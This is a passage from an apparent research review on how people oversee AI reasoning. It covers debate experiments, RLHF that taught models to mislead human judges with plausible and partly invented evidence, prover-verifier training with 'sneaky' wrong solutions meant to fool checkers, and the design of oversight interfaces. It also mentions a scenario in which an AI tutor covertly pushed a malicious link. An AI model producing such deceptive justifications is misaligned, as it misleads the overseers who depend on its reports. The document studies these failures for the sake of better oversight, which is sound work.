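| Judges right when the AI was wrong | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (p = 0.213) |

Here "the AI was right" means the model's most common answer over 20 attempts was correct. The two suggestions clearly helped when the AI was right and had little effect when it was wrong. The two gains differ by 12 points, but that is only about 1.7 times the standard error of the difference, so it could be chance.

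Xu and colleagues call the pattern overreliance because, when the AI's main answer was wrong, judges still adopted one of its suggestions 61 per cent of the time. But they were no less accurate on those questions than people working alone. Some judges would presumably have chosen the same wrong answers unaided, and the AI's second suggestion may sometimes have been right. On these figures, the suggestions failed to help people catch errors, which is a less serious problem than causing new ones.

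The suggestions worked best when they made checking easier. On questions about long stories, for example, a suggested answer gave judges something specific to look for in the text. On tedious puzzles, some judges relied on a wrong suggestion to save effort. Showing two suggestions wasn't neutral either, because judges tended to favour the first, even when the second was correct. Every judge who saw the answers also saw the explanations, so the experiment can't show whether the explanations helped, or whether their brevity mattered.

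Xu and colleagues also had GPT-5-mini break each question into smaller ones, ask people for help with those it was unsure about, and combine the results into a final answer. This did not significantly change accuracy overall, and it failed completely on the 17 questions about deception. In one conversation, an AI tutor secretly tried to get a user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini turned the conversation into ten questions about gardening, such as how to remove weeds. None of them was about the tutor's behavior, so the people helping never got to consider whether it was suspicious.

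### Short arguments on both sides

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposite answers and a person decides between them. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed this method in 2018, on the theory that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. If so, the judge might reach the right answer even on a question where they couldn't trust either system's answer alone.

Early experiments used human writers in place of AI. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, hired 14 writers to read stories of about 5,000 words and argue for a right or a wrong answer to questions about them. Each argument had at most 500 characters, or roughly 80 to 90 words, and came with one to three excerpts from the story. The writers earned more when judges chose the answer they had argued for, especially if that answer was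 wrong.

The 194 judges had 90 seconds with the story, far too little to read it. Some saw only the story, some also saw the excerpts for both answers, and some saw the arguments as well. On the half of the questions with the most plausible wrong answers, judges were right 68.0 per cent of the time with the story alone, 73.3 per cent with excerpts, and 71.7 per cent with excerpts and arguments. The excerpts helped but adding the arguments did not, and Jain and colleagues later found something similar with quotations and reasoning.

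Longer arguments were slightly more persuasive. The share of judges who chose an answer rose by 1.2 percentage points for every ten extra words in its supporting argument (p = 0.001). Arguments for right and wrong answers were about equally long. Length was not randomized, so the longer arguments may also have been better, but Steyvers and colleagues found a similar effect with longer explanations.

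In a single round of arguments, neither side can expose the other's mistakes. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added counter-arguments, gave judges five minutes per judgement and kept only the best 16 of 32 judges. With excerpts alone, these judges were right 74.8 per cent of the time and wrong 17.5 per cent, and they declined to answer the rest. With arguments and counter-arguments added, they were right 72.2 per cent of the time and wrong 20.7 per cent. The difference was not significant, and it almost disappeared when the payments rewarded judges for answering only when they were at least 75 per cent sure.

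### Debate against a single adviser

Later experiments were more favourable to debate. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), by Carro, Mester and colleagues, describes a 2023 study in which Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate beat a single adviser when the debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues also hid the text from judges, and found that judgements were more accurate when the debaters were optimised to persuade. Their human judges reached up to 88 per cent accuracy on reading-comprehension questions.

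In these studies, the single adviser argues for an assigned answer that is right half the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 50 per cent. The judge can ask it questions. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people, half of them sceptical of mainstream views on COVID-19, to judge claims about the disease before and after hearing from GPT-4o. The model cited scientific sources over three rounds, either as a single adviser of this kind or as two debaters.

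Grouping the results by whether the adviser was right gives these figures:

| | Before the advice | After the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Judges agreed with a right adviser | 61.9% | 83.9% |
| Judges agreed with a wrong adviser | 39.1% | 62.6% |
| d′ | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| c | −0.01 | −0.66 |

The adviser made judges much more willing to agree with it but hardly any better at telling right advice from wrong. About half of the judges who started with the right answer gave it up when the adviser wrongly contradicted them. Citations did not prevent this, perhaps because the adviser chose them to support its side. Across all claims, judges' accuracy was 61.4 per cent before the advice and 60.0 per cent after it.

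Accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 per cent with two debaters. Debate's advantage over the single adviser came mostly from people with mainstream views, whose final accuracy was 71.1 per cent after debates and 56.0 per cent after the adviser. For sceptics, the figures were 69.0 and 64.3 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance. Rahman and colleagues did not include a group that saw the cited sources without argument, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from the evidence.

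Carro and colleagues tested debate on obscure scientific topics, such as the safety of "mirror life", and gave the debaters no special source to read. Claude Opus 4.5 argued each side in three turns of at most 100 words each, so a judge read up to 600 words. Each judge saw only one debate. Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3 per cent before the debate to 57.6 per cent after it (p = 0.028). With a single adviser, it stayed about the same (51.3 per cent before and 48.8 after).

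That gain of 16 points probably overstates the benefit. The group began well below the 50 per cent expected from guessing, so some improvement was likely anyway, and its final score is not clearly better than guessing. Two other groups also read debates before discussing them with others. One improved from 52.0 to 63.0 per cent and the other from 50.5 to 54.3, though neither gain was significant after correction for multiple tests. Judging by the reported percentages, the three groups had about 320 judges in total, and their combined accuracy rose from roughly 48 to 59 per cent. The benefit therefore looks real, but closer to 10 points than 16.

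Taking a vote among judges who had each read the debate improved accuracy, and weighting the votes by the judges' confidence gave the best result, 65.3 per cent. Discussing the debate with other people afterwards did not help.

### Why the results on debate differ

| Experiment | What the judge read | Judge's access to sources | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parrish and colleagues, one round | Up to 500 characters a side, with excerpts | The story, for 90 seconds | No better than excerpts alone |
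| Parrish and colleagues, two rounds | The same, with counter-arguments | The story, for up to 5 minutes | No better than excerpts alone |
| Jain and colleagues | Two full AI outputs, twice as long as any other format | Quotations and the open web | No better than no help; worse than evidence alone |
| Rahman and colleagues | Three rounds a side, with questions from the judge | Sources that the debaters cited | Better than before the debate and than a single adviser |
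| Carro and colleagues | Three turns a side, up to 100 words each | None supplied | Better than before the debate |

The most important difference is what each experiment compared debate with. Parrish and Jain compared it with evidence alone, and debate did no better or did worse. Rahman and Carro compared it with a single adviser or with the judge's own first answer, and debate did better. These results are compatible, because a second debater can undo much of the harm of a one-sided argument and still leave the judge no more accurate than someone who sees only the evidence. Palod's experiment with for-and-against explanations also lacked an evidence-only group.

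Debate may also need to give judges information they can't easily find themselves. Michael's and Khan's judges couldn't see the text, so a debater could settle the question by quoting it. Parrish's judges already had the excerpts, and Jain's could search the web. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies missing information rather than when it has to change a belief. Their human judges had no text to consult and knew far less about the topics than Claude did.

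The quality of the arguments could also explain some of the failures. Jain and colleagues had not trained their AI to argue for both answers, and their judges did about as well as people with no help, whether the AI's own verdict was right or wrong. Jain and colleagues suspect the judges ignored the text because there was so much of it. Rebuttals alone don't seem to be enough, since Parrish's second round added them without benefit.

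Argument length doesn't track whether judges became more accurate in these studies. Arguments of under 100 words a side didn't help Parrish's judges, and far longer outputs didn't help Jain's, but arguments of up to 300 words a side helped Carro's. A fairer test would give the same debaters the same hidden text, then compare judges who see the full debate with judges who see only the passages the debaters quote. If both groups did equally well, showing judges the arguments would add risk without improving accuracy.

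## What happens when explanations are optimised for human approval?

Most experiments so far have used explanations that nobody had selected for persuasiveness. Chen's reasons and Palod's summaries, for example, were what a language model wrote when asked. But companies train their models partly on human ratings. If raters miss more errors when answers come in a certain format, training can favour that format without anyone intending it.

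### How approval can favour a misleading format

Suppose a model can support its answers with either quoted evidence or a confident summary. Suppose also that judges accept right answers equally often in both formats, but accept more wrong answers with the summary.

| | Quoted evidence | Confident summary |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted | 80% | 80% |
| Wrong answers accepted | 30% | 50% |
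| All answers accepted, if 80% are right | 70% | 74% |
| All answers accepted, if 40% are right | 50% | 62% |

The summary gets more approval although the answers are no better. Its whole advantage comes from wrong answers that judges accept, so when the share of wrong answers triples, the advantage also triples, from 4 points to 12. Approval is therefore a less reliable measure on hard questions, where companies most need a reliable one.

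Training can turn a small advantage into a large one. Suppose the model starts by using summaries and quotations equally often and gets 80 per cent of its answers right. In each round, the company keeps the answers that judges accepted and trains the model to imitate them. The ratio of summaries to quotations grows by a factor of 74/70, or about 1.06, per round. Summaries make up 75 per cent of answers after 20 rounds and 94 per cent after 50. By then, judges accept 49 per cent of the model's errors, up from 40 per cent, although neither the model's accuracy nor the judges' care has declined.

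Approval doesn't always favour the misleading format. If p is the share of answers that are right,

approval = p × correct acceptance rate + (1 − p) × false acceptance rate.

If quoted evidence also led judges to accept 90 per cent of right answers, it would receive more approval than the summary whenever the model was right more than two thirds of the time.

Approval and accuracy conflicted in Jain's fact-checking experiment. On the low-confidence sentences, judges agreed with the AI about 74 per cent of the time when they saw its reasoning and verdicts, and about 62 per cent when they saw only quotations. A company that trained its AI for agreement would choose to show the reasoning and verdicts, although judges were less accurate when they saw them than when they saw only quotations.

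### A test with human judges

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) was the first direct test of whether training for human approval makes people accept more errors. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) usually relies on a reward model, a second model that learns to predict human ratings and then scores the first model's outputs during training. The reward model can learn the raters' blind spots along with their good judgement.

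In one task, a small language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five people recruited through the freelancing site Upwork, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. They could see the passage, but reading it would have taken about 15 minutes. In the other task, a model wrote programs, and ten students with experience in Python had ten minutes to decide whether each program worked. They could write and run their own tests. Judges in both tasks earned more for correct verdicts and did not know whether an output came from before or after the training.

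For the questions, the researchers trained one version of the model using a reward model that imitated earlier judges' verdicts on such arguments, and another using general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare two models' replies. They had too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest tests. Students in a pilot study had checked programs in much the same way, with an average of 2.4 simple tests each.

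| | Questions, trained on judges' verdicts | Questions, trained on general preferences | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs accepted, before and after | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |
| Mistaken verdicts, before and after | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Change in share of all outputs accepted | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |

The false acceptance rates cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training, so the rise can't be due to a change in which questions it got wrong. With the model trained on judges' verdicts, people's accuracy was worse than chance.

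The models' accuracy barely changed, so the method used for Chen's hiring experiment gives a rough estimate of which outputs received the extra approval. By this estimate, almost all of it went to wrong outputs. Per 100 outputs, judges accepted about 11, 8 and 14 more wrong ones in the three cases, while the number of right ones they accepted changed by about −5, +1 and 0.

After the training, 71 and 76 per cent of individual judges did worse in the two question-answering versions, and 90 per cent did worse in programming. They don't seem to have become careless. Judges used the full three minutes on the questions before and after the training, and the students judging programs spent slightly longer and wrote slightly more tests afterwards. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly on whether their outputs were correct. Those models became more accurate, and their errors misled people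 far less often, which suggests that the reward caused the problem, rather than training in general.

The training made the arguments more consistent and their evidence, some of it invented, more plausible, but it did not make the outputs crisper. The programs became harder to read, so students could not follow the logic and had to rely on their own tests, which the faulty programs often passed.

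### Was the training realistic?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious flaws in the training. In the question-answering task, the code cut each passage so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86 to 88 per cent of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model could therefore rarely work out the right answer, and the reward models, which were never given the passage, could not check it. Training could improve little except how convincing the argument sounded. When Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reran the original training, the resulting models gave the same letter, A or B, about 98 per cent of the time.

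Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training on general preferences with a newer model that reasoned before answering, and gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 per cent, whereas in the original set-up it had stayed near 50. When they cut the passages again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to guessing. But it no longer fell as the reward rose, so the missing text can't be the only cause of that fall in the original.

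The critics did not repeat the test with people, and their findings don't change the fact that Wen's judges accepted many more errors from the trained models. The findings instead raise doubts about whether competent training would produce such models. This criticism applies less to the programming result, because the training code cut off only about a third of the problem descriptions. However, it also limited the length of the programs, which may have encouraged dense code that was hard to read.

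Wen and colleagues told the critics that they limited information by design, as in realistic human evaluation. This is a weak defence of using a model that can't see the passage it has to answer questions about, but a better defence of the reward model. A judge who reads only the argument must base the reward on that alone, and many overseers read a rationale without opening the evidence behind it. Chandna and colleagues themselves accept that optimising for human approval creates an incentive to mislead. They add that this has happened in deployed systems trained on users' reactions rather than paid annotators' ratings.

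### Do raters reward longer or shorter answers?

Optimising for human approval would push models towards crisp explanations only if raters preferred short ones. Most of the evidence suggests that they prefer longer answers, though the strength of this preference varies a great deal. *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which compares AI judges with human annotators in several languages, found the strongest human preference for length in Hindi, where people asked which response was more relevant chose the longer one 85.6 per cent of the time. By contrast, *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) found that chosen responses were only slightly longer than rejected ones, and that length alone could not reliably predict people's choices.

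People may also choose longer answers because those answers are better. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), the higher-quality output was also the longer one in 99.3 per cent of the human comparisons. People chose it only 66.9 per cent of the time, so they were not just picking the longer output. In a follow-up, 12 annotators made 300 judgements on pairs in which the researchers had reversed which output was longer. Even this could not fully separate length from quality, since a longer output may contain more useful analysis.

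Training can exaggerate a mild preference. Wen and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Singhal's group, in which a model trained on a reward model of users' upvotes produced long responses of lower quality. Replacing people with AI raters might increase the pressure towards longer responses, because some of the models in *PRIMEAPE* favoured them more than people did, GPT-4o mini by 11.3 points.

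None of these studies measured whether longer explanations led raters to accept more wrong answers, though Steyvers' experiment found that they raised confidence. If anything, training on approval seems likely to make explanations longer. A company can still impose a length limit, for example by capping summaries of a model's reasoning at fifty words. Training would then select for the most convincing fifty words, which might leave out the step that would have exposed an error.

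### Wrong explanations of news headlines

People can resist a wrong explanation if they notice a flaw in it. *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested which wrong explanations people resist. Its 589 participants each rated 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), saw an AI's verdict on each, and could then revise their rating. About half the verdicts were wrong. For 300 participants, each verdict came with a short explanation by GPT-3, while the other 289 saw only the verdict. The study used only the most relevant and least repetitive explanations, so it tested GPT-3's better explanations rather than its typical ones.

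The table gives the average final ratings, calculated from the paper's regression results.

| What the AI gave | False headlines | True headlines |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdict | 1.68 | 3.62 |
| Right verdict and explanation | 1.61 | 3.77 |
| Wrong verdict | 2.39 | 2.61 |
| Wrong verdict and explanation | 2.64 | 2.36 |

Wrong verdicts did most of the harm, moving belief by 0.71 points on false headlines and 1.01 on true ones. Adding an explanation moved belief another 0.25 points in the wrong direction for both kinds of headline. Together, the wrong verdicts and explanations were enough to make people find false headlines more believable than true ones. Explanations of right verdicts moved belief by only 0.07 and 0.15 points.

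The paper's coefficients for true headlines (−1.72 for a wrong verdict and a further −0.72 for the explanation) are interaction terms. They look larger than the actual change, which is found by combining them with the effects on false headlines.

Danry and colleagues also report that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points on true headlines and 0.29 on false ones. Honest explanations often confirm what readers already believe, which leaves less room for their ratings to move, so the difference doesn't necessarily mean that deceptive text is more persuasive.

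An explanation is logically valid if the verdict must be true whenever the explanation is true. Validity made a significant difference when the AI called a false headline true, but not when it called a true headline false. People believed the false headlines less when the explanation was invalid (p = 0.02). Their average rating was then about 2.35, close to the 2.39 for a wrong verdict with no explanation.

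A gap in the logic, like the contradictions in some of Kim's explanations, is one of the few flaws a reader can find without outside knowledge. Training on approval would tend to remove such flaws. Before this training, Wen's model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and judges noticed. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent.

The evidence on sparseness is mixed. In a 2024 preprint of *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI systems*, each additional claim in a deceptive explanation was associated with 0.13 points less belief in false headlines (p < 0.05), which fits the idea that a single crisp reason persuades better than several. But longer deceptive explanations were more persuasive for true headlines, and length had no clear effect for false ones. The study did not deliberately vary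 the number of claims or the length, and it used only 28 headlines. In a parallel experiment with 610 people and trivia statements, wrong verdicts had a large effect, but adding explanations did not significantly increase it.

### Training solutions to be checkable

An alternative is to reward a model for text that helps a checker tell right from wrong. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried this at OpenAI with school maths problems. They aimed for completeness, meaning that the checker accepts the model's right solutions, and soundness, meaning that it rejects wrong ones, even those written to fool it. In this report's terms, the ideal is a correct acceptance rate of 100 per cent and a false acceptance rate of zero.

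The training alternates between a large model that writes solutions and a much smaller one that checks them:

1. The small model learns to predict which solutions are right, from a balanced set of right and wrong ones.
2. The large model writes solutions in one of two roles. In the helpful role, it earns reward for right solutions that convince the checker. In the "sneaky" role, it earns reward for wrong ones that do.
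3. The checker starts again with the new solutions added to its training set, so it learns to catch the errors that fooled its predecessor.

Kirchner and colleagues tested whether the solutions also became easier for people to check by asking 75 contractors to judge them, with 45 seconds for each solution. They collected 15,983 judgements. Each contractor saw a balance of right and wrong solutions, so accepting more solutions indiscriminately would not have raised anyone's accuracy.

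When the researchers rewarded a model only for correct answers, its solutions became longer because it solved each problem in several ways, and they eventually became almost unintelligible. People judged them more slowly and less accurately. With checkability training, people became faster and more accurate over successive rounds. By the end, they could check the helpful solutions about as well as those the model wrote before training, and the model had become much better at maths.

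This suggests that clear text can help people catch errors if the training also penalises convincing mistakes. It doesn't show that brevity was responsible, since the study did not vary length separately. When a model was rewarded only for convincing the checker, people's accuracy did not change significantly from round to round. That comparison comes from a pilot with ten people who saw the rounds in order over a month, so practice or fatigue may have affected it. In the same pilot, people became worse at spotting the errors in the sneaky solutions, so text that fools a small model can apparently fool people too.

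The helpful model was less accurate than the one rewarded only for correct answers, a loss the researchers call a "legibility tax". The training worked when the checker was between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the large model's size, measured by computing power, but failed when the checker was much smaller than that or as large as the model. The training also requires problems with known answers, and overseers often lack such answers for the tasks where they most need help.

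To avoid the loss of accuracy, Kirchner and colleagues suggest having one model solve the problem however works best and a second model turn its working into a justification that people can check. The justification would then not be a record of how the first model reached its answer. That may not matter for a maths problem, because a reader can check each step of a proof without knowing where it came from. It would matter more for the paralegal's lease, where a justification can be correct in every sentence and still leave out the schedule.

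## How should an oversight interface present an AI's reasons?

A company that builds an oversight tool controls what the overseer sees, in what order, and what the overseer has to do before moving on, even though it often has no say in how its model was trained or how persuasive the model's text has become. Most of the design choices tested in experiments lead overseers to accept fewer errors, but also to take longer or reject more right answers, so a design team needs to know the drawbacks as well as the benefits.

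### Making people think before they agree

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, borrowed an idea from medicine. A cognitive forcing function is a step, such as a checklist or a compulsory pause, that makes people think at the moment of decision instead of going with a first impression. The researchers tested three of them:

- people made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their mind
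- people waited 30 seconds for the suggestion
- people saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button

The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement for it. A simulated AI suggested both and explained its suggestions with figures for the carbohydrate saved and the similarity in flavour. In a quarter of the meals, it overlooked the main source of carbohydrate. The table gives the results for picking the ingredient.

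| | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forced engagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong suggestion | – | 64% | 48% |

Forced engagement lowered the false acceptance rate by 16 points, but people with no AI still did far better on those meals. Overall accuracy hardly moved. If x is people's accuracy when the AI was right, then for those who saw the explanation at once

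0.75x + 0.25 × 8 = 56,

which makes x 72 per cent. The same sum gives about 67 per cent with forced engagement, so forcing seems to have cost about 5 points on right suggestions. On these rough figures, d′ rose from about 0.2 to 0.5 and c from about −0.5 to −0.2. People became a little better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones, and also less inclined to accept either.

The loss of right answers matters more when the AI is usually right. Out of 1,000 suggestions of which 950 were right, forcing would prevent about 8 accepted errors and lose about 48 right answers. It would be worthwhile only if accepting an error were at least about six times as bad as losing a right answer. Buçinca and colleagues did not test the 5-point loss, so the true ratio could be much lower or higher.

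The three did not differ significantly in the experiment, so it doesn't show that deciding first is the best of them. A 2019 study by Green and Chen, which Buçinca and colleagues cite, does support deciding first. Its participants decided better when the AI's recommendation came after their own unaided decision. But participants in the 2025 hiring experiment also decided first, and the AI's reasoning still led them to accept errors they would otherwise have caught.

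People found the forced versions more complex, and they did best on the AI's errors with the designs they liked and trusted least. The researchers also warn that forcing mostly helps people who enjoy demanding thought. On the whole task, which included choosing a replacement, those people's accuracy on the AI's errors rose from 2 to 11 per cent, while other people's rose from 3 to 6 per cent. But the two groups improved almost equally at picking the ingredient to replace (from 8 to 29 per cent and from 9 to 26 per cent), so the benefits may be less unequal than the researchers suggest.

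Later experiments replaced delays with questions. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed an AI's plan and draft for a writing task. Asking them to look for hidden assumptions in the plan reduced overreliance the most, without adding to their mental effort. Asking what would happen if a step changed worked less well, though people thought it was more helpful. Asking both questions may have been worse than asking one.

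Reflective questions don't always reduce overreliance. According to *First Impressions* (2026), Li's group found that guided reflection alongside explanations reduced overreliance and improved accuracy in predicting diabetes. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), reflective questions made people think more critically about the AI's suggestions, but people still tended to follow the AI when it was wrong. The effect may also fade with repetition. The meal experiment took 15 minutes on average, too short to show whether someone who answers the same question forty times a day would still think about it.

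### Passages, an explanation or both sides

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) compared the main types of help an interface could show, using 80 people recruited online. Each person judged 20 claims, half of them false, which other people had written to be hard to check. GPT-3.5 wrote a short explanation of why each claim was true or false, and reached the right answer on 78 per cent. Some participants saw this explanation, some saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, and some saw both. Others saw an explanation that gave the case for and against the claim.

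In the table, accepting an AI answer means giving the same answer as GPT-3.5's ordinary explanation, even for people who never saw it.

| | Right AI answers accepted | Wrong AI answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 61% | 51% | 0.25 | −0.15 |
| Passages | 79% | 46% | 0.91 | −0.35 |
| Explanation | 87% | 65% | 0.74 | −0.76 |
| For-and-against explanation | 73% | 44% | 0.76 | −0.23 |
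| Passages and explanation | 87% | 57% | 0.95 | −0.65 |

People who read only the explanation accepted nearly two thirds of the wrong answers, which is worse than guessing. The passages improved people's ability to tell right from wrong answers at least as much as the explanation did, without making them as lenient. Evidence-only assistance later did the same in Google DeepMind's fact-checking experiment. However, people spent 2.5 minutes on each claim with the passages, compared with 1.0 minute with an explanation.

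The choice between explanations and passages therefore depends on how often the AI is right. On these figures, explanations give higher overall accuracy once the AI is right more than about 70 per cent of the time. If the AI is right on 950 of 1,000 claims, people with explanations would accept about 76 more right answers and 10 more wrong ones than people with passages, and finish 25 hours sooner. Even ignoring the time saved, passages would be better only if accepting a wrong answer were at least about eight times as bad as rejecting a right one.

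Retrieved passages also work poorly when the search misses evidence. The ten paragraphs contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5 per cent of the claims, and people were much less accurate on the rest.

The for-and-against format corrected most of the overreliance, but people accepted right answers 14 points less often than with an ordinary explanation. Both changes were significant. The format fails when the model can produce a convincing argument for a false claim. One false claim was that Joe Torre, a former New York Yankees baseball manager, ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. The argument against it correctly ranked him fifth, but the argument for it, which only repeated that he was third and cited Wikipedia, misled some readers.

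The format succeeded partly because of flaws in the model's output. In 27 per cent of the cases where people explained their decision, they relied on both sides giving the same answer, which happened because GPT-3.5 failed or refused to argue for the wrong one. With the ordinary explanation, about 41 per cent of those who caught an error did so because the text contradicted itself.

Si and colleagues conclude that adding an explanation to the passages brings no benefit, but the evidence for that is weak because only 16 people used each format. People shown both were about 77 per cent accurate, compared with 73 per cent for those shown passages alone, an estimate that weights their acceptance rates for right and wrong answers by how often the model was right. People shown both also accepted more of the wrong answers (57 per cent against 46), though neither difference was significant.

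### Showing the working one step at a time

Some answers come with step-by-step working instead of sources. *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a better display helps people find a mistake in the working. In the study, 125 students checked solutions to school maths problems. One group read the working as ordinary text. The others saw the problem and a short summary of it on the left, and the same working on the right in one of three interactive forms, with matching colours for matching numbers.

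| | Solutions judged correctly | Faulty step found | Seconds per solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 |
| Text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 |
| Lines of pseudo-code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 |
| Graph of linked steps | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 |

The scores in the first column are less impressive than they look, because nine of each student's ten solutions were wrong. A student who rejected everything would have scored 90 per cent, higher than any group. Part of the interactive displays' effect may have been to make students more suspicious. With only one correct solution per student, there is almost no way to tell how many good answers they would reject in normal use.

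Locating the faulty step is better evidence, because the solutions had four to seven steps and a reader can't identify the wrong one just by being suspicious. Users of all three interactive displays did significantly better on this measure than readers of plain text. The differences in time were not significant. The paper reports the same test statistic for accuracy, locating errors and time, which is almost certainly a mistake, so the exact significance levels deserve some caution.

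It isn't clear which feature helped. The colours resemble the highlights that led students in Nguyen's earlier experiment to accept more wrong answers. They may have had no effect here, or done some harm that the other features outweighed. The setting was also favourable, because undergraduates know school maths well and the problems split neatly into steps, whereas a legal opinion may not.

### Plans, subproblems and templates

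A designer can also ask the model to organise its reasoning. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) had GPT-5 solve the same problems in six ways, then planted errors in some of the results. Fifty people tried to find the errors. False alarms, where a person reported an error in correct reasoning, gave a measure of underreliance that the maths experiment lacked.

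| How the model set out its reasoning | Preferred overall | False alarms | Planted error located |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 12.5% | 60.0% |
| Plain step-by-step text | 22% | 7.7% | 95.5% |
| Majority answer from several attempts | 0% | 12.5% | 73.2% |
| A plan, then the solution | 26% | 19.2% | 57.1% |
| A series of subproblems | 22% | 20.8% | 90.5% |
| A general template, then the solution | 14% | 17.4% | 52.2% |

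Plain text did best on both measures, although more people preferred the plan. Each person judged each format once in this task, so the false-alarm rates of 7.7 and 20.8 per cent probably represent only two and five false alarms. The gap between plain text and the plan in locating errors is much larger and unlikely to be due to chance.

Lim and colleagues stress that people's opinions did not match their performance. Most people chose the series of subproblems as the best format for locating errors, and it had the most false alarms. But people located 90.5 per cent of the planted errors with it, second only to plain text, so their opinion was not far wrong.

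The two experiments tested different changes, which may be why they seem to disagree about whether structure helps. Zhou and colleagues rearranged the same working on the screen, while Lim and colleagues changed the instructions to the model, which also changed the wording and length of its output. There is therefore some support for laying out existing steps clearly beside the problem, but none for asking the model to add a plan.

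### A short summary that opens onto the full record

Reasoning traces are often too long for any of these layouts, so many designers show a summary and let the overseer open the rest. *RETRACE* (Felder, Miller and colleagues, 2025) describes such a display for traces from DeepSeek-R1. A second model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, sorts the trace into phases and summarises each one, and readers can click through to the original text.

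Eighteen people used two versions of the display and the raw trace. With the display, they described the model's strategy somewhat better and found the work easier, and all but one preferred it. But they did not finish significantly faster or judge the final answer more accurately. Seventeen of the 18 judged it correctly with the raw trace, and 17 and 16 did with the two displays. The questions were easy enough that nearly everyone got them right, so the study provides little evidence about whether summaries hide errors.

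A design team should assume that many overseers will read only the summary of an AI's reasons, not the full trace behind it. No published experiment appears to report how often overseers open the trace, but all four experts who tried early versions of ReTrace read the summaries first, and one said "I would just not click the other small boxes". Most of Kim's participants never opened a source, and fewer than half of Chan's chose to see the AI's reasons.

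That assumption makes the content of the summary more important than the link below it. In *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought*, Conklin and North (2026) propose that a summary should state how many steps it covers and which disagreements remain unresolved, and should never merge conflicting claims into one smooth sentence. They have built a prototype but have no results from users yet.

Some teams can't show the full record. Conklin and North point out that OpenAI's hosted service provides summaries but hides the reasoning text, while services for models such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3 return the text.

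### A screen for checking one claim

Suppose a magazine wants to check the claim about Joe Torre, which also stated that he led the Yankees to four World Series championships. That part is true. A cautious screen might work like this:

| Stage | What appears | What stays hidden | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Evidence | The claim in two parts, with quoted passages for each and a notice wherever the search found nothing | The AI's verdict, reasons and confidence | About 1.5 minutes more than reading an explanation |
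| 2. Commitment | A choice of true, false or can't tell for each part, and a request to mark the passage that settles it | The same | Effort, irritation and some lost right answers |
| 3. Comparison | Whether the AI agrees; if it doesn't, the claim goes to a second checker | The AI's reasons | The second checker's time |
| 4. Resolution | For the second checker, both answers, the AI's reason in a sentence, and the passage it relies on | Nothing; the full record is one click away | The reason may persuade the checker wrongly |

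If the passages include Torre's ranking, the first checker marks the second part false. If the AI had called that part true, it goes to a colleague because the two judgments differ. If the search missed the ranking, the checker sees the notice "nothing found on career wins" and knows to look elsewhere. The paralegal with the lease had no such notice, and three highlighted phrases looked like a complete answer.

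The acceptance rates from Si and colleagues give a rough idea of the workload. If the AI is right on 950 of 1,000 claims, a checker with passages would disagree with it on about 227. The AI would be wrong on 27 of those, so seven out of eight second checks would go to claims it had got right. The other 23 errors would pass because the checker would make the same mistake as the AI. With an explanation alone, about 33 errors would pass. The screen would therefore stop at most ten more errors, and it would require 25 extra hours of first checks and over 200 second checks. Easier claims would produce fewer disagreements.

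That might be worth it for a newspaper facing a libel suit, but hardly for baseball. The magazine could save most of the cost by using the full screen only when the AI's confidence is low and showing its verdict immediately otherwise. Buçinca and colleagues and Si and colleagues both suggest adapting the display to the case in this way. But confident errors would then get the least scrutiny.

### What the team could defend

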